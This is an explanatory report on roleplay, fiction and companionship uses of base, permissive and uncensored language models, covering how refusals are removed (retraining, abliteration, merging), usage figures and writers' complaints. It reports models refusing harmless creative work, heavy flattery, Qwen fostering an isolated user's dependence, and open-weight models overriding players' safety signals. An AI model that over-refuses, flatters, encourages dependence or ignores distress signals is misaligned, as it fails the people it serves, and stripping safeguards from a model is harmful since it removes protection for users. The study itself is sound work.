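# Roleplay, Creative Writing and Companionship on Minimally Aligned AI Models: Uses and Risks

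## What are minimally aligned models, and what are roleplay, creative writing and companionship uses?

A minimally aligned model is a language model with few or no trained refusals. A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, and a refusal is its trained tendency to decline requests it classifies as harmful or forbidden. Some models were never trained to refuse, some makers deliberately keep refusals weak, and outsiders remove them from other models after release. Developers use minimally aligned models for interactive fiction, character chat and artificial companions, as well as for coding and document processing.

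What a model will write is different from what a product built on it invites people to do, though the two are easily confused. For example, someone can fall in love with a strictly moderated chatbot, and an office can use an uncensored model to summarise invoices. Distinguishing them requires some background on how a model comes to refuse requests.

### From prediction to refusal

In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run a vast collection of books, articles, code and forum threads through the model and adjust it until it is good at predicting how each passage continues. The model predicts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the n tokens so far. To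 generate text, software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

This stage produces a base model. Such a model needs more than grammar to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a passage from the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, for a job reference. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a passage plausibly, the model has to represent what each character wants and knows.

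A base model does not reliably answer questions, but developers can make it act as a rough assistant with a prompt alone. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's message, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply.

The second stage, post-training, builds that behaviour into the model. Developers use dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), making helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. To indicate which replies they prefer, they may supply example answers, collect ratings from people, or have another model grade replies against written principles. This stage produces the model's refusals, its ability to follow instructions and its familiar courteous tone.

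After release, a developer who builds a product on the model can still set its role and limits through the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. Roleplay services often fill it with a character card, a shareable text file that describes a character and an opening scene. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the developer can also train it further. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) did this with three open-weight models and eleven personas, including a humorous, a deeply caring and a malevolent one, and found that training shaped the persona more effectively than a system prompt did. Training can also have unintended effects. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on third-person stories about human characters, and the characters' traits then appeared in the assistant.

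### Degrees of restriction

Base models have not been trained to refuse requests. Google's Gemma 2 27B, for example, is available both as a base model and in a tuned version. Few people would want the base model as a companion, however, because a companion's character should stay consistent from day to day, and *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes base models as prone to switching between voices, tones and personalities.

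A permissive model has been through post-training, but its own maker chose to teach it few refusals or to let developers who build on it set the limits. One example is Hermes 4, which Nous Research released in 2025.

An uncensored model is an open-weight model released with refusals that someone, usually not its maker, later removed deliberately. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey that found thousands of these models on public download sites, describes three ways to make one: retraining a model to comply, editing it to suppress the internal pattern that produces refusals, and merging an uncensored model with others. Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition combines retraining and editing. The AI service Venice.ai commissioned it from a well-known maker of uncensored models, who started from a model by the French company Mistral.

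Models labeled "uncensored" do not always comply with unsafe requests. A 2025 survey by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that they complied with 74.1 percent of such requests.

Ordinary open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, are released with safety training, and most people who download them never change it. The most tightly controlled arrangement is a closed model behind a company's filters. Users can reach the model only through the company's service, where separate software can check what goes in and what comes out. Character.AI, a character-chat service, works this way from the user's side. According to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, the company shows users a warning when it has filtered an output in their chat. Because these filters are separate from the model, a company can loosen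 them quickly without retraining it. A person who uncensors a downloaded model is instead removing its safety training.

eSafety uses "commercial baseline model" for any model as its maker commercially released it, before others modify it. Despite the similar name, such a model is usually not a base model, and it may refuse many requests.

### What stays when the refusals go

Removing a model's refusals leaves its other habits, such as following instructions, in place. *Willing but Unable* (2026), a study of models that write code, found that an edit of this kind reduced refusals to zero or nearly zero, and the models still produced valid code.

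The edit, usually called abliteration, also has side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested the common claim that it changes nothing else, using two model families, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. In both, the edited versions were more optimistic and gave longer justifications. Expressed confidence fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen. A developer who switches to an uncensored version therefore gets a somewhat different character, and cannot know in advance exactly how it will differ.

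For companionship, flattery is the more important habit left over when refusals are removed. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, includes a user who wants to claim 90 percent of a house as a home office in protest and asks the model for validation. The reply endorsed the spirit of the protest at some length before declining the claim. If a model can flatter and refuse in the same reply, the two habits are separable, and there is little reason to expect that removing refusals would also remove flattery. That last point is an inference, since the audit covered only models with their refusals intact.

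The helpful manner starts to form before post-training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how closely a model is behaving like its default assistant. They then shifted the activity of two base models, which had no post-training, along this direction. The base models increasingly completed sentences about their own purpose as a therapist or consultant might, and listed traits such as friendly and kind. Post-training evidently built the assistant by drawing on examples of helpful people in the training text, and removing refusals does not remove what the model learned from those examples.

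### What it means for a model to speak as a character

In an influential paper published in *Nature* in November 2023, Shanahan and colleagues describe the polite assistant as a role the model plays, like any other character. Their account is based on how models predict text. A conversation opens with text the user does not see, which describes a speaker and may include sample lines. The user's message comes next, and the model continues the document. The most likely continuation is what a person of that description would say.

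The opening description of the character is short and the conversation may be very long, so each exchange adds to the character or overwrites it. A user can shift the model into quite a different role without meaning to. The model's roles come from the novels, screenplays and transcripts in its training data. Love triangles are common in these texts, and with suitable cues the model will play the rejected lover.

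Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser and illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. The model gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever having chosen an object, so if the user regenerates the final reveal, a different object may appear that fits equally well. A character's childhood or feelings for the user are likewise undetermined until the text specifies them. Shanahan and colleagues call this "role-play all the way down", which is a reason to doubt the popular idea that removing a model's refusals reveals its real self. On their view, a moderated assistant that explains it cannot love anyone is playing a part just as much as an uncensored companion that declares its love.

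The account was about base models and left open how well it would hold after reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. Marks and colleagues extended it in 2026. They argue that post-training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a model learns in pre-training. They do not settle whether that character accounts for everything an AI assistant does, or whether some goal-directed behaviour comes from outside any character.

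How closely a model keeps to its default Assistant persona depends on the conversation. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems pose as users in conversations of up to fifteen turns with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with a hundred conversations for each type of subject. The models stayed close to the default persona when helping with coding and writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI itself. In one case, Qwen promised an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever and never pointed them toward other people. Nobody had removed that model's refusals or tried to trick it. All three models drifted, but the users were simulated and none of the three was a frontier model, so it is uncertain how large the effect is in current products.

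Fiction shows a pull the other way, towards caution. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, had six models play the characters of 40 books and scripts from partway through the plot. At 3,846 decision points, they compared the character's choice with the one the same model made without the personality in its instructions. The characters stayed recognisable, but the stories were flatter and cooler than the originals, and only seven of 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. On about one choice in six, the model kept to its cautious default where the character would have pressed on. Even when a character card establishes who the character is, the underlying model largely determines how far that character will go, so the same model could plausibly produce both a timid villain and an over-devoted confidant.

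### Three uses, and the slide between them

In creative writing, the user wants a text and the model helps produce it. A novelist drafting a murder scene may make it as graphic as the genre allows, but works as the story's author rather than as a character in it, cutting what doesn't work and intending the rest for readers. The case is hard because a request to describe a killing, seen without its context, looks much like the requests that post-training teaches models to decline.

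In roleplay, the user plays a character in the story. In a fantasy game, for example, a player types what her ranger does next, and the model answers as the innkeeper or the ranger's estranged brother. Perhaps nobody will reread the text. She can play for a year and grow fond of the brother without the game becoming companionship. It is still roleplay as long as she comes back for the story and could start another one without feeling that she had left somebody.

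Companionship is a lasting relationship with one artificial character, as a friend, partner or confidant. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed sixteen people who had a romance with an AI when they were between 18 and 25. One, a 21-year-old user of the companion app Replika, described "a nightly ritual" in which she finished studying, went to bed and texted her companion until she fell asleep. During that period she gave up video games and calls with friends. Such relationships can also involve roleplay. Another participant told her companion she was pregnant, a fiction she used to build a future with him, and the two acted out check-ups and shopping for baby clothes.

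A single conversation can move from creative writing to roleplay to companionship. Suppose the novelist, stuck on the murder, asks the model to answer questions in the detective's voice. The interview goes well, and she keeps talking to the detective, first about the case and then about her own bad week. The detective is sympathetic because that fits the character as the text has developed it. A month later, she opens the chat every night and has made no progress on the manuscript. She never changed the model or its settings, or decided to acquire a companion.

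*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. In 10.2 percent of the posts, the relationship had grown unintentionally out of practical use, while in 6.5 percent the user had sought one. Members often described a bond that began in creative collaboration. The percentages are rough because a language model sorted the posts, a second model agreed with it only moderately, and popular posts may not represent the membership. Relationships with ChatGPT or other OpenAI systems appeared in 36.7 percent of posts, compared with 2.6 percent for Character.AI and 1.6 percent for Replika. On this forum, at least, users drifted into companionship mostly with a moderated, general-purpose assistant.

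The weapons and hacking scenarios that dominate AI safety discussion are examples of catastrophic misuse, which is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, chiefly through biological, chemical or large cyber attacks. The novelist in the example above does not fit this definition because they intended only to finish a chapter.

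## How much are AI models used for roleplay and companionship?

According to published figures, roleplay and companionship account for less than half a percent of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and more than half of the text that open-weight models process on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Both figures can be right because the two companies serve different people and count different things. Neither has published a figure for minimally aligned models alone.

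### The OpenRouter study

OpenRouter lets developers and individual users send requests to hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. The lead author, who designed the study and did the analysis, works at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and three of the other four authors work at OpenRouter. Both companies have a commercial interest in a large market with many competing models, so the study's interpretations deserve more caution than its counts.

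The team worked with metadata and never saw the conversations. The metadata recorded the time of each request, the model that answered it and the number of input and output tokens. To identify subject matter, the team used labels that OpenRouter had attached to about 0.25 percent of prompts, from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. A Google text classifier processed up to the first 1,000 characters of each sampled prompt and returned one or more categories with a confidence score. The team dropped labels that scored below 0.5 and grouped the rest under headings such as programming, translation and roleplay. Consistent labels exist only from May 2025, so the roleplay results cover about seven months, although the study as a whole goes back further.

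The sample is large, since a quarter of a percent of billions of requests is millions of prompts, but who opted in matters more than its size. A discount attracts people who watch their spending, and roleplay is one of the cheaper uses on the platform, so the sample could overrepresent it. People with embarrassing chats may have kept them private, which would make roleplay look less common than it is.

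The classifier also sees at most 1,000 characters, roughly 170 words of English. If it receives the system prompt, those words are probably the start of a character card, so the label reflects how the scene was set up and misses what happens later in the conversation. For example, a tavern adventure that turns explicit would probably still be classified as a game.

Roleplay made up about 52 percent of the tokens that open-weight models processed, and programming came second with 15 to 20 percent. Within roleplay, nearly 60 percent of tokens were classified as roleplaying games, 15.6 percent as writers' resources and 15.4 percent as adult content. The mix varied widely by developer. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the tokens for DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models had the most open-weight traffic. For Alibaba's Qwen models, programming made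 up 40 to 60 percent.

In May 2025, closed models handled about 70 percent of roleplay traffic, compared with 22 percent for open-weight models from outside China and 8 percent for Chinese open-weight models. By late 2025, the closed share had fallen to 42 percent and the non-Chinese open-weight share had risen to 43 percent, leaving about 15 percent for Chinese models. The figures in the text imply a ratio of nearly three to one between non-Chinese and Chinese open-weight roleplay, but the caption on the accompanying chart describes the two as evenly divided. The 42 percent figure for closed models appears only in the text.

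### Estimating the total

The 52 percent is a share of open-weight traffic only. By late 2025 open-weight models carried about one third of all tokens on OpenRouter, so roleplay on these models came to

1/3 × 0.52 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17 percent of everything. If closed models handled 42 percent of roleplay, open ones handled the other 58 percent, and total roleplay R follows from

0.58 × R ≈ 0.17, so R ≈ 0.30.

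Roleplay would then make up roughly 30 percent of all tokens, and adult roleplay a little under 5 percent (0.30 × 0.154 ≈ 0.046).

This estimate is rough, mainly because its inputs come from different periods. The one third and the 42 percent describe late 2025, while the 52 percent describes the months since May. Open-weight models averaged only 26.7 percent of tokens over the whole year. Combining that average with the May split, when open models had 30 percent of roleplay, gives a total of 46 percent instead of 30 percent.

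Other figures in the study help narrow the estimate. Programming exceeded half of all tokens in the last weeks covered, so roleplay is unlikely to have reached 46 percent. Even 30 percent may be high. It implies that roleplay made up about 19 percent of closed models' tokens, yet programming and technology made up more than 80 percent of Anthropic's traffic and about 58 percent of OpenAI's. Google and the smaller closed providers would have needed enough roleplay traffic to bring the average up to 19 percent. Aubakirova and colleagues also leave prompts without a clear category out of most of their charts, so the 52 percent is probably a share of labelled traffic, and the share of all traffic would be lower. The data support only a rough estimate that roleplay accounts for between a fifth and a third of labelled tokens.

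The 5 percent figure for adult content is even less reliable. The paper puts Google's adult category under roleplay, but the web version of Aubakirova and colleagues' study lists it separately. If the web version is correct, some adult traffic is outside the roleplay total and is missing from the 5 percent. The estimate also assumes that closed and open models have the same proportion of adult roleplay, which seems unlikely because some closed providers forbid it.

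### Most of this traffic ran on ordinary models

These numbers don't measure demand for uncensored models, because the study's distinction between open and closed models doesn't show which ones refuse requests. An unmodified copy of Llama 3.3 70B and an uncensored version would both count as open.

The ranking of open-weight makers by volume suggests that people mostly use ordinary models. DeepSeek leads with 14.37 trillion tokens, followed by Qwen with 5.59 trillion, Meta with 3.96 trillion, Mistral with 2.92 trillion and OpenAI's open-weight models with 1.65 trillion. Google is tenth with 0.82 trillion, and Nous Research, which makes the permissive Hermes 4, is not in the top ten. Closed models, whose refusals outsiders cannot remove, still accounted for about two fifths of roleplay at the end of the period.

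Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that roleplayers like open models partly because they are "often less constrained by content filters". That may well be true, but they can't test it with their metadata, which don't include refusals or motives. Price would also explain the pattern. Roleplay had very high volume and cost no more than the median of $0.73 per million tokens, and the open models were mostly cheap.

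### Why ChatGPT and Claude show so little

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports very different proportions. Games and role-play made up 0.4 percent of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9 percent, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.4 percent is about 10 million messages. David Deming, one of the study's authors, explained in the newsletter forklightning that a model assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

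Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports an automated analysis of about 4.5 million conversations from free and paid individual accounts. It classed 2.9 percent of conversations as affective, meaning that the user had an emotional or psychological need, such as for advice, counselling or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent of conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1 percent.

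Counting tokens instead of conversations can by itself produce much of this gap. Suppose someone has a hundred conversations in a month. Ninety-nine are a single question and answer, and one is a roleplay of a hundred exchanges. Each exchange adds 300 tokens. A language model does not retain earlier requests, so the software normally resends the whole conversation at every turn. The model therefore processes 300 tokens on the first exchange of the roleplay, 600 on the second and 30,000 on the hundredth. The roleplay totals 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,515,000 tokens, about 98% of the month's total, although it is one of a hundred conversations.

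| Unit of count | Roleplay | Everything else | Roleplay's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| User's messages | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| Tokens processed | 1,515,000 | 29,700 | 98% |

The same month of use yields a share of 1 percent, 50 percent or 98 percent, depending on what is counted. Real services reduce this effect by dropping old messages from long conversations. Coding tools also send a lot of text, and programming requests on OpenRouter routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens. Counting tokens therefore overstates roleplay relative to short questions but probably understates it relative to code.

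ChatGPT and OpenRouter also have different users. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by July 2025, many of whom used it for everyday tasks such as finding a recipe or improving an email. OpenRouter attracts people who want to choose their own model, and it markets itself directly to roleplayers. Its *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* includes instructions for connecting Janitor AI, a service for chatting with user-made characters, and SillyTavern, a chat program for roleplay enthusiasts. Aubakirova and colleagues call their data a representative view of large-scale use, but that is hard to accept for this category.

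Claude is unusual in the other direction. Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content and trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, and it says this training is one reason for the low figure. People who want that kind of conversation have good reason to use other models, so although the figure is a fair measure of what happens on Claude, it is a poor guide to how many people want an artificial partner.

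The three studies also define roleplay differently. Anthropic's researchers first removed conversations about creating content, including stories and fictional dialogue, and then kept roleplay conversations only if the user had sent at least four messages. OpenAI classifies fiction as writing, but puts games and role-play under self-expression, along with greetings and small talk. OpenRouter's roleplay category includes creative dialogue and writers' resources. The conversation of the novelist from the previous section, who asked for a murder scene and ended up confiding in her detective, could be categorized differently in each study.

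Companionship is harder to classify than roleplay because it has no particular topic. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a dull day at work may want company, but a classifier may label the message only as a question about a manager. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) instead classified the role that participants gave ChatGPT. It was an advisor in 47.6 percent of turns, an assistant in 38.1 percent and a companion in 14.2 percent. The companion role was most common in spoken conversations and grew over time. Its share is about seven times OpenAI's figure of 1.9 percent, but they could both be correct, since people can ask for advice about their marriage or seek company by talking about football.

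Small or self-selected samples produce high figures too. Willison (2024) cites a *Washington Post* analysis which found that creative writing and roleplay together made up 21 percent of 458 queries from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot exchanges. Deming, in forklightning, disputes a *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, because the ranking drew on online forums. His objection is sound, since people post about a chatbot they are attached to far more readily than about one that helped with a spreadsheet. But his data cover only ChatGPT, so they cannot rule out heavy companion use on services built for it.

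### What the 2026 figures add

Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter usage has grown since the study. The investor Tunguz found in mid-2026 that they generated 69.1 percent of the tokens that could be assigned to named open or closed models, about double their share in late 2025. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese open models alone accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's usage by July 2026, up from a small fraction in March.

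Multiplying 69.1 percent by the old 52 percent gives an unreliable estimate of roleplay's new share, 36 percent, because much of the new traffic may be coding or automated work. If so, roleplay's share of open-weight tokens has fallen even if people roleplay more than before.

Newer public data do not settle how much AI models are used for roleplay. OpenRouter's *Task classification market share*, a data feed covering the previous seven days, sorts traffic into code, data, agents and general, with no separate group for roleplay. OpenRouter also publishes a list of popular roleplay models, led by versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and by Hy4 flash, but it ranks them by total traffic, so a model that programmers use heavily can top the list with little roleplay use.

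In May 2026, OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings* listed Janitor AI first with 31.2 billion tokens, followed by SillyTavern with 8.53 billion and HammerAI with 5.79 billion. Chub AI, one of the companion services that Australia's regulator questioned, had 4.1 billion. The eighteen listed apps total about 62.6 billion tokens, so Janitor AI accounted for about half, and a few specialised front ends generated most of the listed traffic. OpenRouter does not give the period over which it counted, so these volumes cannot be converted into a share of the platform's total traffic.

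OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but reports only broad topics, so it doesn't separate role-play from other self-expression. In Anthropic's later analysis of one million Claude conversations, described by the University of Michigan, users sought personal advice in about 6 percent of conversations. Of those, 12 percent were about relationships, or about 0.7 percent of the total. Asking for relationship advice is different from using Claude for companionship, so this does not update the 2025 companionship figure.

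### Who is missing from the logs

The OpenAI and Anthropic studies cover only adults. For children, the best figure here comes from an eSafety survey of 1,950 people in Australia aged 10 to 17. Eight percent had used an AI companion, which eSafety estimates at around 200,000 children nationally, while 79 percent had used either a companion or an assistant. The 8 percent includes children who tried a companion once as well as those who use one every night. It also depends on what counts as a companion. A child who confides in a homework assistant could be left out, and eSafety notes that assistants are acquiring companion-like features. Gallup found a much higher share in 2026 when it asked people aged 15 to 22 about using AI as a companion.

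The ChatGPT and Claude data also leave out dedicated services. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined one of these, Character.AI, where the balance looks quite different from that on a general assistant. Only about 5 percent of the popular character descriptions set up a non-intimate relationship, while most were openly intimate or hinted that intimacy was possible. One character in that 5 percent, a "happy awkward family", still had 35.5 million interactions. Because these are character descriptions rather than chat logs, they indicate what attracts people to the service but not how often chats become sexual.

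Usage data from OpenRouter, OpenAI and Anthropic exclude people who download a model and run it on their own computer. This self-hosted use is the part of the market that matters most for minimally aligned models. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge this gap for small models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The share of these models on OpenRouter fell, but their total use may have grown, because people self-host them more than any others. SillyTavern, for example, can connect to any model, but OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through its own service.

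Uncensored models are probably over-represented in this hidden use because they are distributed as downloads, and running one privately avoids a provider's rules as well as its records. Researchers have found indirect evidence in GitHub applications built on uncensored models and in private servers left exposed to the internet, but neither source gives a total number of users. The OpenRouter figures could therefore overstate how common roleplay is among AI users generally while missing much of the roleplay on uncensored models.

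## Why do writers and developers choose models that refuse less?

People who write fiction with AI, and developers who build products for them, say they choose models that refuse less because moderated models interrupt harmless stories, soften villains and write uniform prose. Open-weight models, which include all uncensored ones, are also cheap, can run privately and stay available when a company changes its rules. Some of these reasons are well supported, but there is little evidence that removing refusals makes a model a better writer.

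### Refusals in harmless fiction

Current models still refuse some harmless creative requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested models on typical tasks in interactive story design, such as writing dialogue trees and inventing puzzles. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. A safety filter blocked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from completing four prompts, two of them for puzzles, because it classified them as cyberattack material. Several retries also failed. Other refusals disappeared when the researchers tried again or stated that the content was fictional.

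Some models also refused for a reason unrelated to harm. One was given a half-finished design that mentioned a character's childhood fear of bananas, and it declined on the grounds that it would be making things up. Koenitz and colleagues fixed this by telling the model that it was a narrative designer whose job was to invent content. This caution is useful when an assistant answers factual questions, and an uncensored version of the model might well keep it.

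How often models refuse harmless requests depends heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) screened six recent commercial models. The models refused at most 2.8 percent of prompts on XSTest, an older set of safe questions that sound dangerous, but between 15.2 and 45.2 percent on FalseReject, a newer and harder set. Neither test focuses on fiction.

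The same study separated the model's refusals from blocks imposed by the provider's filters. On another hard set of harmless prompts, a filter blocked 17.4 percent of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model refused a further 6.2 percent, so the filter caused about three quarters of the failures. A developer who runs an ordinary open-weight model on a private server has no such filter, and may find the remaining refusals tolerable without uncensoring the model.

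A model can also comply with a request but change the writing in ways the writer didn't ask for. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) held 24 writing sessions with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, combining four literary forms with six topics. In each session they made requests designed to provoke bad habits. For example, they asked for a hero who realises that lying was the only way to save the day, and checked whether the model added a moral lesson. The model moralised in 25 percent of sessions and softened the emotional tone in 20.8 percent.

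Moralising was more common in sessions on harmless topics, such as making breakfast (five of twelve), than in those on sensitive ones, such as a serial killer (one of twelve). If safety training were the only cause, the opposite would be more likely. But the numbers are very small, and the three annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as moralising. Excessive flattery was far more common, appearing in 91.7 percent of sessions.

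Some researchers think a writing assistant should refuse more often. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) collected 22 creative writers' reactions to refusals of innocuous requests, including replies that writers should do the exploring themselves. It proposes supporting writers with adjustable compliance, which would let them choose when the assistant holds back, unlike a filter that mistakes a puzzle for a cyberattack.

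### Villains who lose their cunning

Stories need convincing antagonists, and a model trained to be considerate may play them badly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Each model received a character profile and a scene, with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. An AI judge then listed every inconsistency with the profile and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

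S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the severity ratings, Dₘ is the worst single rating and T is the number of turns the character spoke. The last term compensates for the extra chances to make a mistake in a long dialogue.

Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so models had nearly as much trouble playing selfish characters as playing villains. The pattern held whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as an actor playing the part, and letting models reason before answering did not help.

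Some failures came from crude aggression rather than excessive kindness. In one scene, two scheming fantasy rulers confront each other outside a tower. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.AI, wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. Claude's villains were hostile but lacked the patience and deceit that made the characters dangerous.

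Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' weak portrayals of villains, and Claude Opus 4.1's rank of 16th among 18 model versions at playing them is consistent with that. However, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked lower, and neither is known for especially strict safety training. Models also lost more points on villains described as loyal (3.74 on average) than on cruel ones (3.33), although there is no obvious reason safety training would suppress loyalty. The scarcity of villains may be part of the cause, since they made up only 2.6 percent of the characters in the full collection from which the team drew its test. The team did not test an uncensored version of any model, which would have been the most direct check.

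A model that plays a villain without breaking character can create a different problem by overriding the player's safety signals. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as game antagonists, with instructions to stay menacing and in character but to respect those signals. Another AI system played users with various plausible goals in 240 conversations per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to break character, while the two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, overrode the safety signals.

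Both open-weight models were the ordinary versions, with their safety training intact. A roleplayer who complains that Claude spoils the scene has a fair point, but the alternative in this experiment was a villain who kept going after the player had signalled discomfort. A developer who removes refusals to get a villain who stays in character would need some other way to make the model stop.

### Why the prose becomes uniform

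A chatbot given the same prompt several times may write nearly the same story each time. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave one model the opening words "Without a goodbye" three times. In all three stories, a woman named Elara vanished and left a man with one side of the bed cold.

They trace much of this uniformity to the people who rate replies during post-training, who tend to prefer familiar text even when an unusual reply is just as good. To check this, the team took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct and estimated how likely a base model was to write each one. Raters tended to score the more likely reply as more helpful.

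Training on such ratings sharpens the model's existing preferences. Among replies of equal quality, the new probability of a reply y to a prompt x is proportional to a power of the old one:

P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Here α measures how strongly the raters prefer typical text, and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure typicality.

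Suppose a model can produce three equally good plots for a story that begins "Without a goodbye", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, then γ is 3. Each new probability is the cube of the old one divided by the sum of the cubes, 0.125 + 0.027 + 0.008 = 0.160.

| Plot | Before | Cubed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lover disappears | 50% | 0.125 | 78% |
| A friend moves away | 30% | 0.027 | 17% |
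| The last star goes out | 20% | 0.008 | 5% |

The story about the star now appears a quarter as often, although nobody rated it as worse. Two writers who send the same prompt now have a 64 percent chance of getting the same plot, up from 38 percent. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.12, γ would be 6 and 95 percent of the stories would be about the vanished lover.

The team also measured variety at successive stages of training in Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1 70B. They had each version continue poems and scored how much the results differed in meaning, out of a maximum of 100 percent. The base model scored 45.4 percent. The score fell to 20.8 percent after training on example answers and to 10.8 percent after preference training. Much of the loss came before preference training, so raters' taste for the familiar explains only part of it.

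Writers can recover some of this variety without changing models. Zhang and colleagues asked for five responses together with their probabilities, which kept Tülu's poems at about 30 percent. Human raters scored the variety of the resulting stories at 3.06 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.74 for ordinary requests. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers at once worked about as well.

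Post-training does not always narrow a model's output, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' output was more varied than the data they were meant to match, and that further training on examples could correct both too much and too little variety. In fiction, models still generally tend towards sameness. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that models' story continuations had two to four times less entropy, a measure of unpredictability, than people's. The gap grew with post-training and correlated strongly with writing quality.

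These findings are a better reason to try a base model, or one trained on varied fiction, than to try an uncensored model. Abliteration targets refusals, but the narrowing affects every kind of reply, including a poem about a pond. An uncensored model would probably write the same story about Elara with fewer limits on its content.

### Does removing refusals improve the writing?

A strong model that refuses some requests may write better than a weak one that refuses none. In Koenitz and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 4.01 out of 5. Claude Fable 5 came second with 3.91, despite four blocked prompts. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scored 3.23, Mistral Small 4 scored 2.92 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 2.72. People who make uncensored models often start from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families.

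An obvious weakness of the ranking is that its main judge was Claude Sonnet 5. Koenitz and colleagues removed signs of which model wrote each text, but a Claude judge might still favour prose like its own. The tasks also test story design more than live roleplay. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 3.30, although DeepSeek's models are among the most popular for roleplay on OpenRouter, so roleplayers evidently care about other things too.

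Removing refusals can also damage a model, though the damage is often slight. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) compared several tools on standard tests. Two of them lowered scores on school mathematics problems by an average of 0.13 and 0.28 percentage points, while a third, Heretic, caused larger changes. Maths scores are a poor guide to whether a model can still write dialogue, and the shifts in optimism and confidence described earlier might matter more to a novelist.

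None of these experiments compared the fiction of one model before and after its refusals were removed. A proper test would ask both versions to write the same scenes, including villains and explicit or violent material, and have human readers judge the results without knowing which version wrote them. It would count refusals separately so that they don't affect the quality scores. It would also include a strong moderated model at a similar price, since many developers are choosing between that and a model that refuses less.

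### Cost and privacy

Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the appeal of open models on OpenRouter to lower cost, transparency and the freedom to customise them. Cost matters especially in long roleplay. The hundred-exchange roleplay in the previous section would cost about $1.11 at OpenRouter's median price. At ten times that price, it would cost about $11, which could exceed a user's monthly subscription.

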